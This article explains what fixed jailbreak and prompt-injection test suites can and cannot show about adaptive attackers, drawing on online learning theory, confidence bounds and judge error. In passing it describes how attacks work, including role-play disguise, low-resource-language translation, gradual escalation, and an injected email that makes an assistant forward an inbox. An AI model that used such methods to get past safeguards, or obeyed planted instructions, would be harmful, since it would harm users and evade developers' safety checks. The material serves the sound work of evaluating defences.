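# What static attack suites can and cannot certify about adaptive adversaries

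## Fixed attack collections and attackers who react

A static attack suite is a collection of hostile inputs that testers assemble before they examine an AI system and then send to it unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that produce the harmful behaviour the testers are aiming for. Developers and outside evaluators run these suites on large language models partly because every model then faces the same inputs. Attackers outside the laboratory can read an answer, work out why an attempt failed and send something else. Online learning theory, the branch of machine learning that studies repeated decisions against an opponent, has different guarantees for opponents who react and opponents who do not.

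Suppose a developer holds 100 recorded attacks that all worked against last year's model. Eighty are single prompts and twenty are conversations of several turns. The developer replays all 100 against the successor model, and four of them work. The attack success rate is 4%, counting each conversation as one attack.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, who tries to get round the restrictions on its output. The user disguises a request that the developer has trained the model to refuse, for example as role-play or encoded text. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while working, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as text,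 so it may carry out the planted instructions as if the user had given them. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might follow instructions in one of the emails and forward the inbox to a stranger.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a good defence against jailbreaks differs from a good defence against injections. Refusal is enough against a jailbreak, but an agent facing an injection has to ignore the planted text and still finish the user's task with the genuine data around it. An agent that halts at anything suspicious would have a very low attack success rate but be of little use, so injection benchmarks usually also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

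### How testers build and score a suite

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a current suite was built. The team began with about 12,000 public prompts that make hazardous requests in plain words, and ran them on twelve models. They kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, and ranked those by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 for each of eleven hazard categories, for a total of 264 seed prompts. To disguise the seeds, the team took twelve known jailbreak techniques, tried various configurations on about fifteen separate prompts against three models, and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. Each of eight open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) then received the seeds plain and in disguise, one prompt at a time and with no memory of the others.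 The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% for the disguised ones, over the eleven techniques that the team could score.

One of the three models used to choose configurations was also among the eight under test. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap afterwards and warn that their results may overstate that model's weakness. A suite is not static with respect to any system used to build it.

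Two other benchmarks are often used as sources of fixed attacks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 harmful behaviours and provides a standard procedure for testing whether an attack method can elicit them from a model. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates office, messaging, travel and banking environments in which an agent with software tools encounters planted instructions. Its first version paired each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment. Banking, for example, had 16 tasks and 9 goals, which made 144 cases, and the four environments together had 629. By the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the number of cases had passed 900.

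Neither HarmBench nor AgentDojo is static by design. HarmBench fixes the behaviours and the scoring, but each attack method under test generates its own prompts. A static suite results when someone saves the prompts that a method found for one model and reuses them on another. Debenedetti and colleagues say they do not intend AgentDojo as a fixed set of attacks, because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. But AgentDojo comes with generic attacks already written, and researchers often run only those. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses these built-in attacks as its static condition. The 100 attacks in the example are old prompts that worked against an earlier model when they were published. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls it common practice to test defences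 on such prompts.

Scoring takes a judge. If $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the attack inputs, $f(x_i)$ is the target's answer and $y$ is the behaviour in question, then HarmBench computes

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\bigl(f(x_i),\,y\bigr),$$

where the classifier $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. What counts as a success is a choice. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour even if, say, the resulting computer code contains errors, since they want to measure safeguards and not competence. They also found that the length of answer that testers let the model produce could shift success rates by up to 30% under older scoring methods. AgentDojo uses ordinary program code as its judge, which checks afterwards whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model for this job because an injection good enough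 to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well.

### Replaying a prompt and replaying a conversation

A single prompt is simple to replay. The tester sends the recorded text in a new session and judges the reply. The reply can still vary between runs because most models generate text partly at random. HarmBench removes this variation by making the model select the most probable next token every time.

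Conversations are harder. In the notation of *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, the target's reply at turn $t$ is

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the attacker's message and $H_{t-1}$ is everything that both sides have written so far. A replay keeps the messages $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and lets the new target write its own replies. From the second turn onwards the recorded messages therefore arrive in a conversation that their author never saw. Suppose the old model answered the first message with a list, and the attacker's next message asked for more on the second item. If the successor declines to give a list, the next message refers to nothing. A live attacker would notice and try another way in. The replay carries on with the script, and the failure that it records may mean that the successor is safer or only that the script has lost its thread.

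One large collection of fixed attacks, the MHJ dataset, holds 537 multi-turn jailbreak conversations written by people (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, 2026). *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) uses replay to find out how much of a successful conversation the attacker needed. The experimenters drop the early messages, send the rest in a new session, and check whether the attack gets as far as before. They caution that this procedure cannot show whether the dropped turns helped the attacker think of the later ones, a limit that applies to replay in general. Because replay tests only the inputs that a search found, running the same search again on a new target could do better or worse than the replay.

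### The online learning game

The game is played between a player and an adversary over $T$ rounds. In the simplest version, the player has a fixed, finite set of actions. In round $t$, the player picks an action $X_t$, usually with some randomness, and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The player then learns either the loss that every action would have incurred in that round (full-information feedback) or only the loss of the action taken (bandit feedback).

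Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, set up the adversary in a way that looks odd at first. The adversary writes down all the loss functions $f_1,\dots,f_T$ before play begins, but each function takes as its input the player's whole history of actions. The list can thus contain a plan for every contingency, and committing to it in advance costs the adversary nothing. An adversary free to use the history in any way is adaptive. An oblivious adversary must choose functions that satisfy

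$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t) = f_t(x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1},x_t)$$

for every current action $x_t$ and every pair of histories $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ and $x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1}$. In words, exchange the player's past for any other past and the loss of today's action stays the same. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of a small investor who holds one stock at a time. The trades are too small to move prices, so the market is oblivious to the investor. A fund large enough to move prices would face an adaptive market. Between the two extremes lie adversaries with bounded memory, whose losses may depend on the last $m$ actions and nothing earlier.

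Arora and colleagues allow every type of adversary, including the oblivious one, to be malicious and have unlimited computing power, so "oblivious" in this sense doesn't mean ignorant or well-meaning. Theorists measure the player's performance by regret, which compares it with the best fixed action, or by policy regret, which also accounts for the adversary's reactions.

### From the game to a test

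The defender is the player. The rest of the correspondence runs as follows.

| In the game | In a security test |
|---|---|
| Action | The version of the model or filter that the defender runs |
| Round | One attack, either a single prompt or a whole conversation |
| Loss of 1 | A harmful output |
| Full-information feedback | Running each attack on every candidate version |
| Bandit feedback | Seeing only how the deployed version answered |
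| Oblivious adversary | A recorded list, sent whatever the earlier answers were |
| Adaptive adversary | An attacker whose next attempt depends on earlier answers |

The text of attack 37 in the example dates from last year. As long as each attack opens a new session, whether the successor gives a harmful answer to attack 37 does not depend on which version handled the first 36. The suite therefore meets the formal condition for an oblivious adversary. If the target answers partly at random, the loss becomes the probability of a harmful answer, which still lies between 0 and 1. A live attacker does not meet the condition, because the text of attack 37 would have been different if another version had answered the earlier attacks.

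For the twenty conversations, whether a replayed script is oblivious depends on what counts as a round. It is oblivious if a round is a whole conversation, but not if each turn is a round. In that case, the outcome of turn three depends on which version wrote the replies to turns one and two, even though the script is unchanged.

A larger difficulty is that the player in the theory learns, while most deployed models do not learn between attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which the attacker revises the prompt after each failure while the defence keeps nothing from the attacks it has blocked or let through. In the game, such a defender plays the same action in every round. It corresponds to one of the fixed actions against which theorists measure the learner, so theorems about learners do not describe it.

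Some defences fit the learner's role. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that detects unfamiliar jailbreaks and then trains further on them, which comes close to picking a new version each round. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) presents a defence that updates while an attacker is still searching. A developer who studies last month's attacks before releasing this month's filter also fits the role, but updates slowly.

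### Who reacts, and to what

The word "adaptive" causes trouble here because machine learning and security researchers use it differently. He et al. observe that machine learning papers tend to mean an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers mean one who refines an attack through repeated contact with the target. They propose calling the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

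An attacker who knows that a filter exists and how it works can design prompts that it should miss, without ever querying the defence. Nasr and colleagues want every defence to face opponents of this kind, with ample computing power. A list of 100 prompts designed this way is still fixed, so it meets the formal condition for an oblivious adversary. A guarantee against oblivious adversaries has to hold for the worst fixed list anyone could write, even someone who knows how the defender makes decisions. The 100 attacks in the example are just one list, written with another model in mind. A replayed suite is therefore usually a much weaker opponent than the oblivious adversary of the theory.

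Other attackers revise between sessions. The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gives an attacking model up to fifteen attempts at a task. The attacker keeps its earlier inputs, the target's responses and the scorer's feedback, while the target has no record of previous attempts. PAIR, an early automated attack of this type, needs about twenty queries, whereas He and colleagues note that the strongest search methods can take hundreds for a single task.

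An attacker can also choose each turn within a single conversation based on the target's answers. Crescendo starts with harmless requests and escalates in small steps, so that no single message looks dangerous. The target also has the conversation in memory, which may help either side, so Jain and colleagues treat the target's memory as a setting that the tester must choose and report. A static suite can include attacks designed for the current defence if somebody writes them in time. It cannot reproduce revision between sessions or the choice of turns within a conversation, because both depend on answers the new target has not given when the suite is written.

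The developer can react too. Suppose the developer trains the successor on the 100 recorded attacks, replays them and finds that none works. The suite has not changed, but the model now depends on it, as if the player had seen the losses before choosing an action. The model may have improved generally, or it may have memorized the 100 texts. According to He and colleagues, training on thousands of rewordings of one attack strategy may fix a single weakness and leave the others open. A model may also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the content is harmless. Maple and colleagues give this as one possible reason why three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones.

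Benchmark makers try to prevent such tuning. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 of HarmBench's 510 behaviours as a test set and forbid developers to tune attacks or defences on it, but that rule relies on developers' honesty. Maple and colleagues take the stricter approach of keeping their attack prompts secret. This protection is only partial because their 264 seeds come from a public practice set, so a developer could train on the plain requests without seeing the disguised versions.

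## What a score on a fixed suite establishes statistically

If one of the 100 attacks in the example makes the successor model produce harmful output, and does so again when the testers repeat it, they have shown that a vulnerability exists, regardless of how they found the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often serves as this kind of "existence proof" and need not measure a rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model can produce the harmful output divided by its probability if the model cannot. When the test procedure raises false alarms 1% of the time, a reproduced success has a ratio of about 100. For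 a rare kind of harm, a run with no successes has a ratio close to 1, because a model capable of the harm would probably have passed too.

The 96 failures show only how the successor handled those inputs on that occasion. To conclude anything about other attacks, the testers have to treat the suite as a random sample from some larger population, and the conclusion then covers only that population. To show this limit, Kaur defines $Q$ as the distribution that the test attacks come from and $P$ as the distribution of attacks that the model will meet in use. All of the model's harmful behaviour could lie in a region where samples from $Q$ almost never fall and samples from $P$ almost always do. Zero successes on samples from $Q$ therefore give no upper bound on the success rate under $P$, unless the testers have a separate reason to think that the two distributions are alike.

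Kaur also compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench (a list of 520 harmful requests) and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and a security tester would need to compare the benchmarks with real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

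Testers who rerun a suite on a new version of a target can draw conclusions about the attacks in the suite without assuming that those attacks represent a wider population. If attack 12 failed against the old filter and works against the new one, the update has reopened a known hole. If the target answers partly at random, testers should repeat the attack on both versions before attributing the change to the update. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents that manage computer networks, compares defences in the same way on 240 attack scenarios. In 24 of them, an agent that used a language model as its safety check took an unsafe action while an agent with a "policy gate" did not, and the reverse never happened.

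Estimating how much two models differ on attacks in general takes many more prompts. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 prompts per model would have only a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

### The bound for zero successes

Now suppose that a developer draws 300 attacks at random from some population and none of them works. Let $p$ be the share of the population that would work. The probability that all $n$ attacks in a sample fail is $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

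$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p_{\max}) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p_{\max} \approx 3/n$. With 300 attacks, the exact limit is 0.99% and the approximation is 1%.

The true rate could still be higher than 1%, but a clean run would then have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of happening. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct limit over many tests. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

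| Attacks, none successful | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.82% | 6% | 95% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 5% |

The rule comes from medical statistics. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. They applied it to published series with no major blood vessel injuries and found that these results were compatible with risks from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the size of the series.

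When some attacks succeed, the Clopper-Pearson method sets the upper limit at the value of $p$ for which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. If the 100 attacks in the example were a random sample, four successes would give an upper limit of 8.9%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to repeated samples of a model's output and points out that the lower limit is zero when no sample is harmful, so a clean run cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails very rarely.

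*NetInjectBench* is one of the few published suites that report an upper limit alongside a result of zero. Its policy gate allowed no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper gives an upper limit of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions and calls the result a "sample-level safety estimate". The formula above gives 1.24% for the same data. The published figure is higher mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one.

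### Conditions for the bound

The bound holds if the attacks are a random sample from the population, the outcomes are independent, the judge is reliable, and nobody has trained or selected the target on the suite. Developers often break the last condition.

A program that fills in an attack template at random could supply a random sample, and the bound would then cover everything the program can write. But somebody kept the 100 attacks in the example because they had worked against last year's model. They may therefore be stronger than the average attack, or weaker if the developer has since trained the successor to resist similar attacks. Either way, the testers cannot name a population that the 100 attacks represent.

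Independence fails when a suite contains families of similar prompts. Suppose that the 300 attacks consist of 30 templates with ten wordings each. If a model resists one wording it will probably resist its siblings, so the other nine tests add less information than nine new templates would. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

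where $m$ is the average size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With $m = 10$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 prompts are then worth about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. If all ten wordings always shared the same fate, the limit would be about 10%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and prefers a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

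Testers also have to count in the right unit. In Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, four of 328 prompts drew an answer rated more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot work out the rate per answer, which is closer to what a user would experience.

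### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of $p = 1\%$, where the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. A clean run of 300 attempts can establish at best a limit of 1% per attempt, so a patient attacker could still be almost certain to succeed.

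Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded. They then asked for 100 answers to each unchanged request, at the default randomness setting of the software that ran the model. By the strictest of their three judges, half of the requests had at least one harmful answer. This is consistent with the first result, because zero successes in 50 single attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8% per attempt, and a much lower rate would be enough for many requests to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. HarmBench's deterministic setting removes the variation between answers that such retries depend on.

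The number of attempts can also decide which of two attacks looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one, GCG, scored 31%. The experimenters had sampled 392 answers per request for the new method and picked the most promising, but took only one answer per request for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests from another study to Llama 2-7B, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best dedicated jailbreak in that study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

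The formula uses a single value of $p$, but attacks differ in difficulty. In the running example, the 100 attacks have an average success rate of 4%. If each attack has a 4% chance on every attempt, about 87% of them will have worked at least once after 50 attempts. If four attacks always work and the other 96 never do, the figure stays at 4% however many attempts are made. A single pass through the suite could give the same score in both cases. Putting the average rate into the formula overstates the result whenever difficulty varies, because repeat successes by easy attacks raise the average without adding to the number of attacks that have worked at least once.

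Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they varied the randomness of a model's answers. The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% across most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because requests that had almost no chance of succeeding at low randomness had a small chance at higher randomness.

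Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread directly. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For large $k$, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

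$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In one simulation they set $a = 0.4$ and $b = 4$, which makes the average success rate 9%. After 100 attempts about 74% of requests would have succeeded, compared with more than 99.9% if all were equally difficult. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slower growth. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but the requests still unbroken after many attempts are mostly the very hard ones.

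An attack's success rate after one attempt is a poor guide to its success rate after many. Feng and colleagues found that an attack that randomly changes the text did worse than a rival against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler baseline missed by about twelve. They caution that the fitted values are specific to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, target and judge.

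These calculations apply to attempts that don't draw on the results of earlier ones. If an expert bases each of a hundred probes on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) excludes even simple retries from its guarantee for a filter. It tests 30 malicious inputs in many variants, but presents the result as a diagnostic that the guarantee doesn't cover.

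### How the judge changes the score

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, again with 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B used written criteria to grade each answer on whether it refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

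One of the attacks translates requests into languages for which models have little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. It ranked first among the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under Qwen3. When the experimenters read the 50 final answers from Vicuna, one of the three models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

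Qwen3 was not always the strictest judge. DeepInception, an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, scored 37.3% with Qwen3 and zero with the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual answers, so they could not tell how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from different definitions of success.

For the unchanged requests sent 100 times, keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, the classifier 80% and Qwen3 50%. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. More attempts also give a judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, and sees 50 answers per request, it will report at least one success for 39.5% of requests even when no answer is harmful.

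Changing the search procedure had an effect as large as changing the judge. On Vicuna, with Qwen3 judging, an attack that rewrites the request led DeepInception by 64% to 32%. The rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds, while DeepInception had one answer. When the experimenters allowed each attack at most five answers and cut the rewriting attack to a single search, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. Because they made both changes at once, the reversal does not isolate the effect of the number of answers. They did not repeat the full experiment to measure chance variation, and Qwen3 also guided two of the attacks it judged.

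### Judge error and the bound

Let $t$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true success rate is $p$, the expected rate of reported successes is

$$q = t\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show how two equally vulnerable systems can receive different scores. In their example, each system gives harmful answers half of the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. The first system scores 60% because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms, while the second scores 46% because they are mostly misses.

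A clean run limits $q$, the rate of reported successes. Since $q$ is at least $t\,p$, the limit on the true rate is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{t}.$$

With 300 attacks and a judge that catches half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. If the testers do not know $t$, they cannot set a limit, since a judge that calls every answer safe returns zero for any model. They also need to estimate $t$ on answers similar to those the new target gives, because a judge may catch nearly all harmful answers in plain English and miss most of those in code or cipher.

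The limit still holds when there are false alarms, but they make runs with no reported successes rare. With $f = 1\%$, a perfectly safe model would get through 300 attacks without a reported success only about 5% of the time. When the count is not zero, testers who know both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, $p = (q-f)/(t-f)$, though any error in the estimates of $t$ and $f$ carries over into $p$.

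### The MLCommons benchmark as a worked case

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 compares each system's answers to the plain seeds with its answers to the disguised ones. Maple and colleagues call the difference in the rate of unsafe answers the Resilience Gap, which was 7.57 percentage points across the eight systems. Without the plain condition, a reader might blame the jailbreak for every unsafe answer to a disguised prompt. The comparison also shows where disguise matters most. For violent crimes the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

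Maple and colleagues used models' answers in trial runs to select both the seeds and the attacks, so neither was drawn at random. They acknowledge that the seeds are not a random sample of each hazard. They chose attacks to cover the eight categories of a taxonomy, and the overall rate depends on that mix. A suite with more role-play attacks would have given the same models worse scores, because role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text.

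The samples are small for measuring rare failures. Each system answered 24 plain prompts per hazard, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers out of 192 across all eight systems. The benchmark's top grade, "Excellent", requires a rate of at most 0.1%, so only a system with no unsafe answers on the 264 plain prompts could earn it. Even if those prompts were a random sample and the judge were perfect, the upper limit on such a system's true rate would be 1.1%, eleven times the threshold. The other four grades depend on how a system's rate compares with that of a fixed reference system. For example, a system is graded "Poor" if its rate is at least three times the reference's.

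The judge is a set of language models, which the team checked against 859 answers labelled by people. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates cannot have held throughout the benchmark. With $t = 83.6\%$ and $f = 37.9\%$, the equation for $q$ gives at least 37.9% for any system, but the observed overall rates were 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% for disguised ones, so solving for the true rate would give a negative number. The labelled answers came from 15 seeds, ten attacks and twelve systems, and the judge's error rates were evidently different in the main run. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the published scores.

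Maple and colleagues are correspondingly cautious about the numbers. They write that the unsafe rates "should not be treated as precise point estimates" but consider the judge stable enough to support relative grades, though they warn that its errors may vary between systems and may not cancel out. They withhold each system's results by hazard because any margin of error they could give would cover sampling variation but not the judge's errors. They also do not interpret the fall in the Resilience Gap from 19.8 points in version 0.5 as progress, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge have all changed. The three smaller models in the new panel had an average gap of about 21 points.

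## What regret bounds guarantee when attacks are fixed in advance

The confidence limits for a clean run apply only when testers draw their attacks at random from a population they can name, which the makers of attack suites rarely do. Regret bounds hold for any list of attacks, even one that an enemy has written. They apply to a defender who keeps choosing between versions of a system, and they limit only how much worse the defender does than the best single version would have done on the same attacks.

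Suppose a developer has ten versions of a filter and faces 10,000 attacks, each a single prompt. Before each attack, the developer picks a version to run. The loss is 1 if the attack gets through and 0 if the filter stops it. In the notation of the online learning game, $K = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$.

### Hedge

Hedge is the classic algorithm for full-information feedback, where the developer can test each attack on all ten versions once it has arrived. It works as follows:

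1. Give every version a weight of 1.
2. Before each attack, draw a version at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and run it.
3. After the attack, find the loss $\ell_t(a)$ of every version $a$ and multiply that version's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(a)}$. Then return to step 2.

If $L_{t-1}(a)$ is the total loss of version $a$ before attack $t$, the probability of running it is

$$p_t(a) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(b)}}.$$

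The learning rate $\eta$ sets how quickly Hedge reacts to failures. With $\eta$ at about 0.043, the best value for this example, one failure cuts a version's weight by 4.2%. If the first attack succeeds against four of the ten versions, the probability of running each of those four drops from 10% to 9.7%, and the probability of running each of the others rises to 10.2%. These cuts compound, so a version with 100 more failures than another is 73 times less likely to run.

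*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the standard guarantee, which the paper credits to Freund and Schapire. With $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln K/T}$,

$$\text{expected regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln K}.$$

In the example, Hedge lets through on average at most about 107 more attacks than the best of the ten versions would have, or about 0.011 more per attack attempted.

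The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a slightly weaker bound by following the total weight $W_t$ of all versions, and sets the tighter one as an exercise. In each round the total weight shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_a p_t(a)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(a)} \le \exp\Bigl(-\eta\sum_a p_t(a)\,\ell_t(a) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}\Bigr).$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The sum on the right is Hedge's expected loss in that round. After $T$ rounds, the total weight is therefore at most $K\exp(-\eta L_H + \eta^2 T/8)$, where $L_H$ is Hedge's expected total loss. It is also at least the weight of the best version alone, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that version's total loss. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

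$$L_H - L^* \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A low learning rate makes the first term large because Hedge shifts weight away from bad versions slowly, while a high rate makes the second term large because single attacks change the weights too much. The recommended rate makes the two terms equal, at about 54 each in the example. The proof does not depend on where the losses came from.

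No algorithm can do much better than the Hedge bound in the worst case. Suppose a coin toss decides, separately for each version, whether an attack gets through. Every defender then expects to lose 5,000 times in 10,000 attacks, but the luckiest of the ten versions will have lost fewer. When $T$ and $K$ are both large, the gap approaches the Hedge bound. This regret is entirely due to luck, since every version is equally likely to stop an attack.

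### Exp3

A developer who sees only how the deployed version responded has bandit feedback, and cannot carry out step 3 of Hedge. Exp3 replaces each missing loss with an estimate. If version $a$ ran in round $t$, its estimated loss is

$$\hat\ell_t(a) = \frac{\ell_t(a)}{p_t(a)},$$

and every version that did not run gets an estimate of 0. Exp3 then updates the weights as Hedge does, with these estimates in place of the true losses.

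Dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely the developer sees each version at work. Suppose an attack would get through a version that has a 20% chance of running. The estimate is $1/0.2 = 5$ when that version runs and 0 otherwise, so its average is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, which is the true loss.

The estimates are right on average but noisy. A version with a 1% chance of running gets an estimated loss of 100 if it runs and fails. Such large estimates are rare, and when the proof weights the squared estimates by the probabilities $p_t(a)$, their expected sum is at most $K$ in each round. With full information, the same sum is at most 1. The number of versions therefore enters the bound as an extra factor inside the square root. Arora and colleagues quote the bound for Exp3 as

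$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{7\,TK\ln K},$$

which is about 1,270 in the example, or 0.127 per attack. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove a bound for a simpler form of the algorithm with 2 in place of 7, which lowers the figures to 679 and 0.068.

| Attacks | Hedge bound, ten versions | Per attack | Exp3 bound, ten versions | Per attack |
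|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 0.107 | 127 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 107 | 0.011 | 1,270 | 0.127 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 0.001 | 12,696 | 0.013 |

Both bounds grow with the square root of $T$, so the bound on regret per attack shrinks towards zero as attacks accumulate. The bounds are weak over short runs. With 100 attacks, a defender can suffer at most 100 losses, and the Exp3 bound in the table is greater than that, so it guarantees nothing.

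### One list and every list

The guarantee for Hedge or Exp3 holds for every table of losses an adversary could write down before the first round, even if the adversary knows which algorithm the defender uses.

An enemy who knows the developer's rule for choosing versions can make every attack succeed if the rule does not randomize. Suppose the developer always runs the version with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties by taking the lowest version number. The enemy can work out which version will face the first attack and write an attack that defeats only that version. That determines the failure counts, and so which version will face the second attack, and the enemy can continue this way to the end of the list. All 10,000 attacks succeed, but each defeats only one version, so at least one of the ten versions would have failed no more than 1,000 times if it had been run throughout.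 *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), another textbook, states the general result that, for any deterministic rule, there is a fixed list on which the rule loses all $T$ rounds while some single action would have lost at most $T/K$.

Against Hedge, the same enemy can calculate every probability in advance, because the weights depend only on the losses in the list. But it cannot predict the random draws, which is enough to keep the expected regret below 107.

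The adversary in the theory can assign any pattern of losses, but a real attacker has to find a prompt that produces it. There may be no prompt that defeats version 3 but no other version. Real attack lists may therefore be less damaging than the worst case, but a developer would need evidence about the filters to know how much less.

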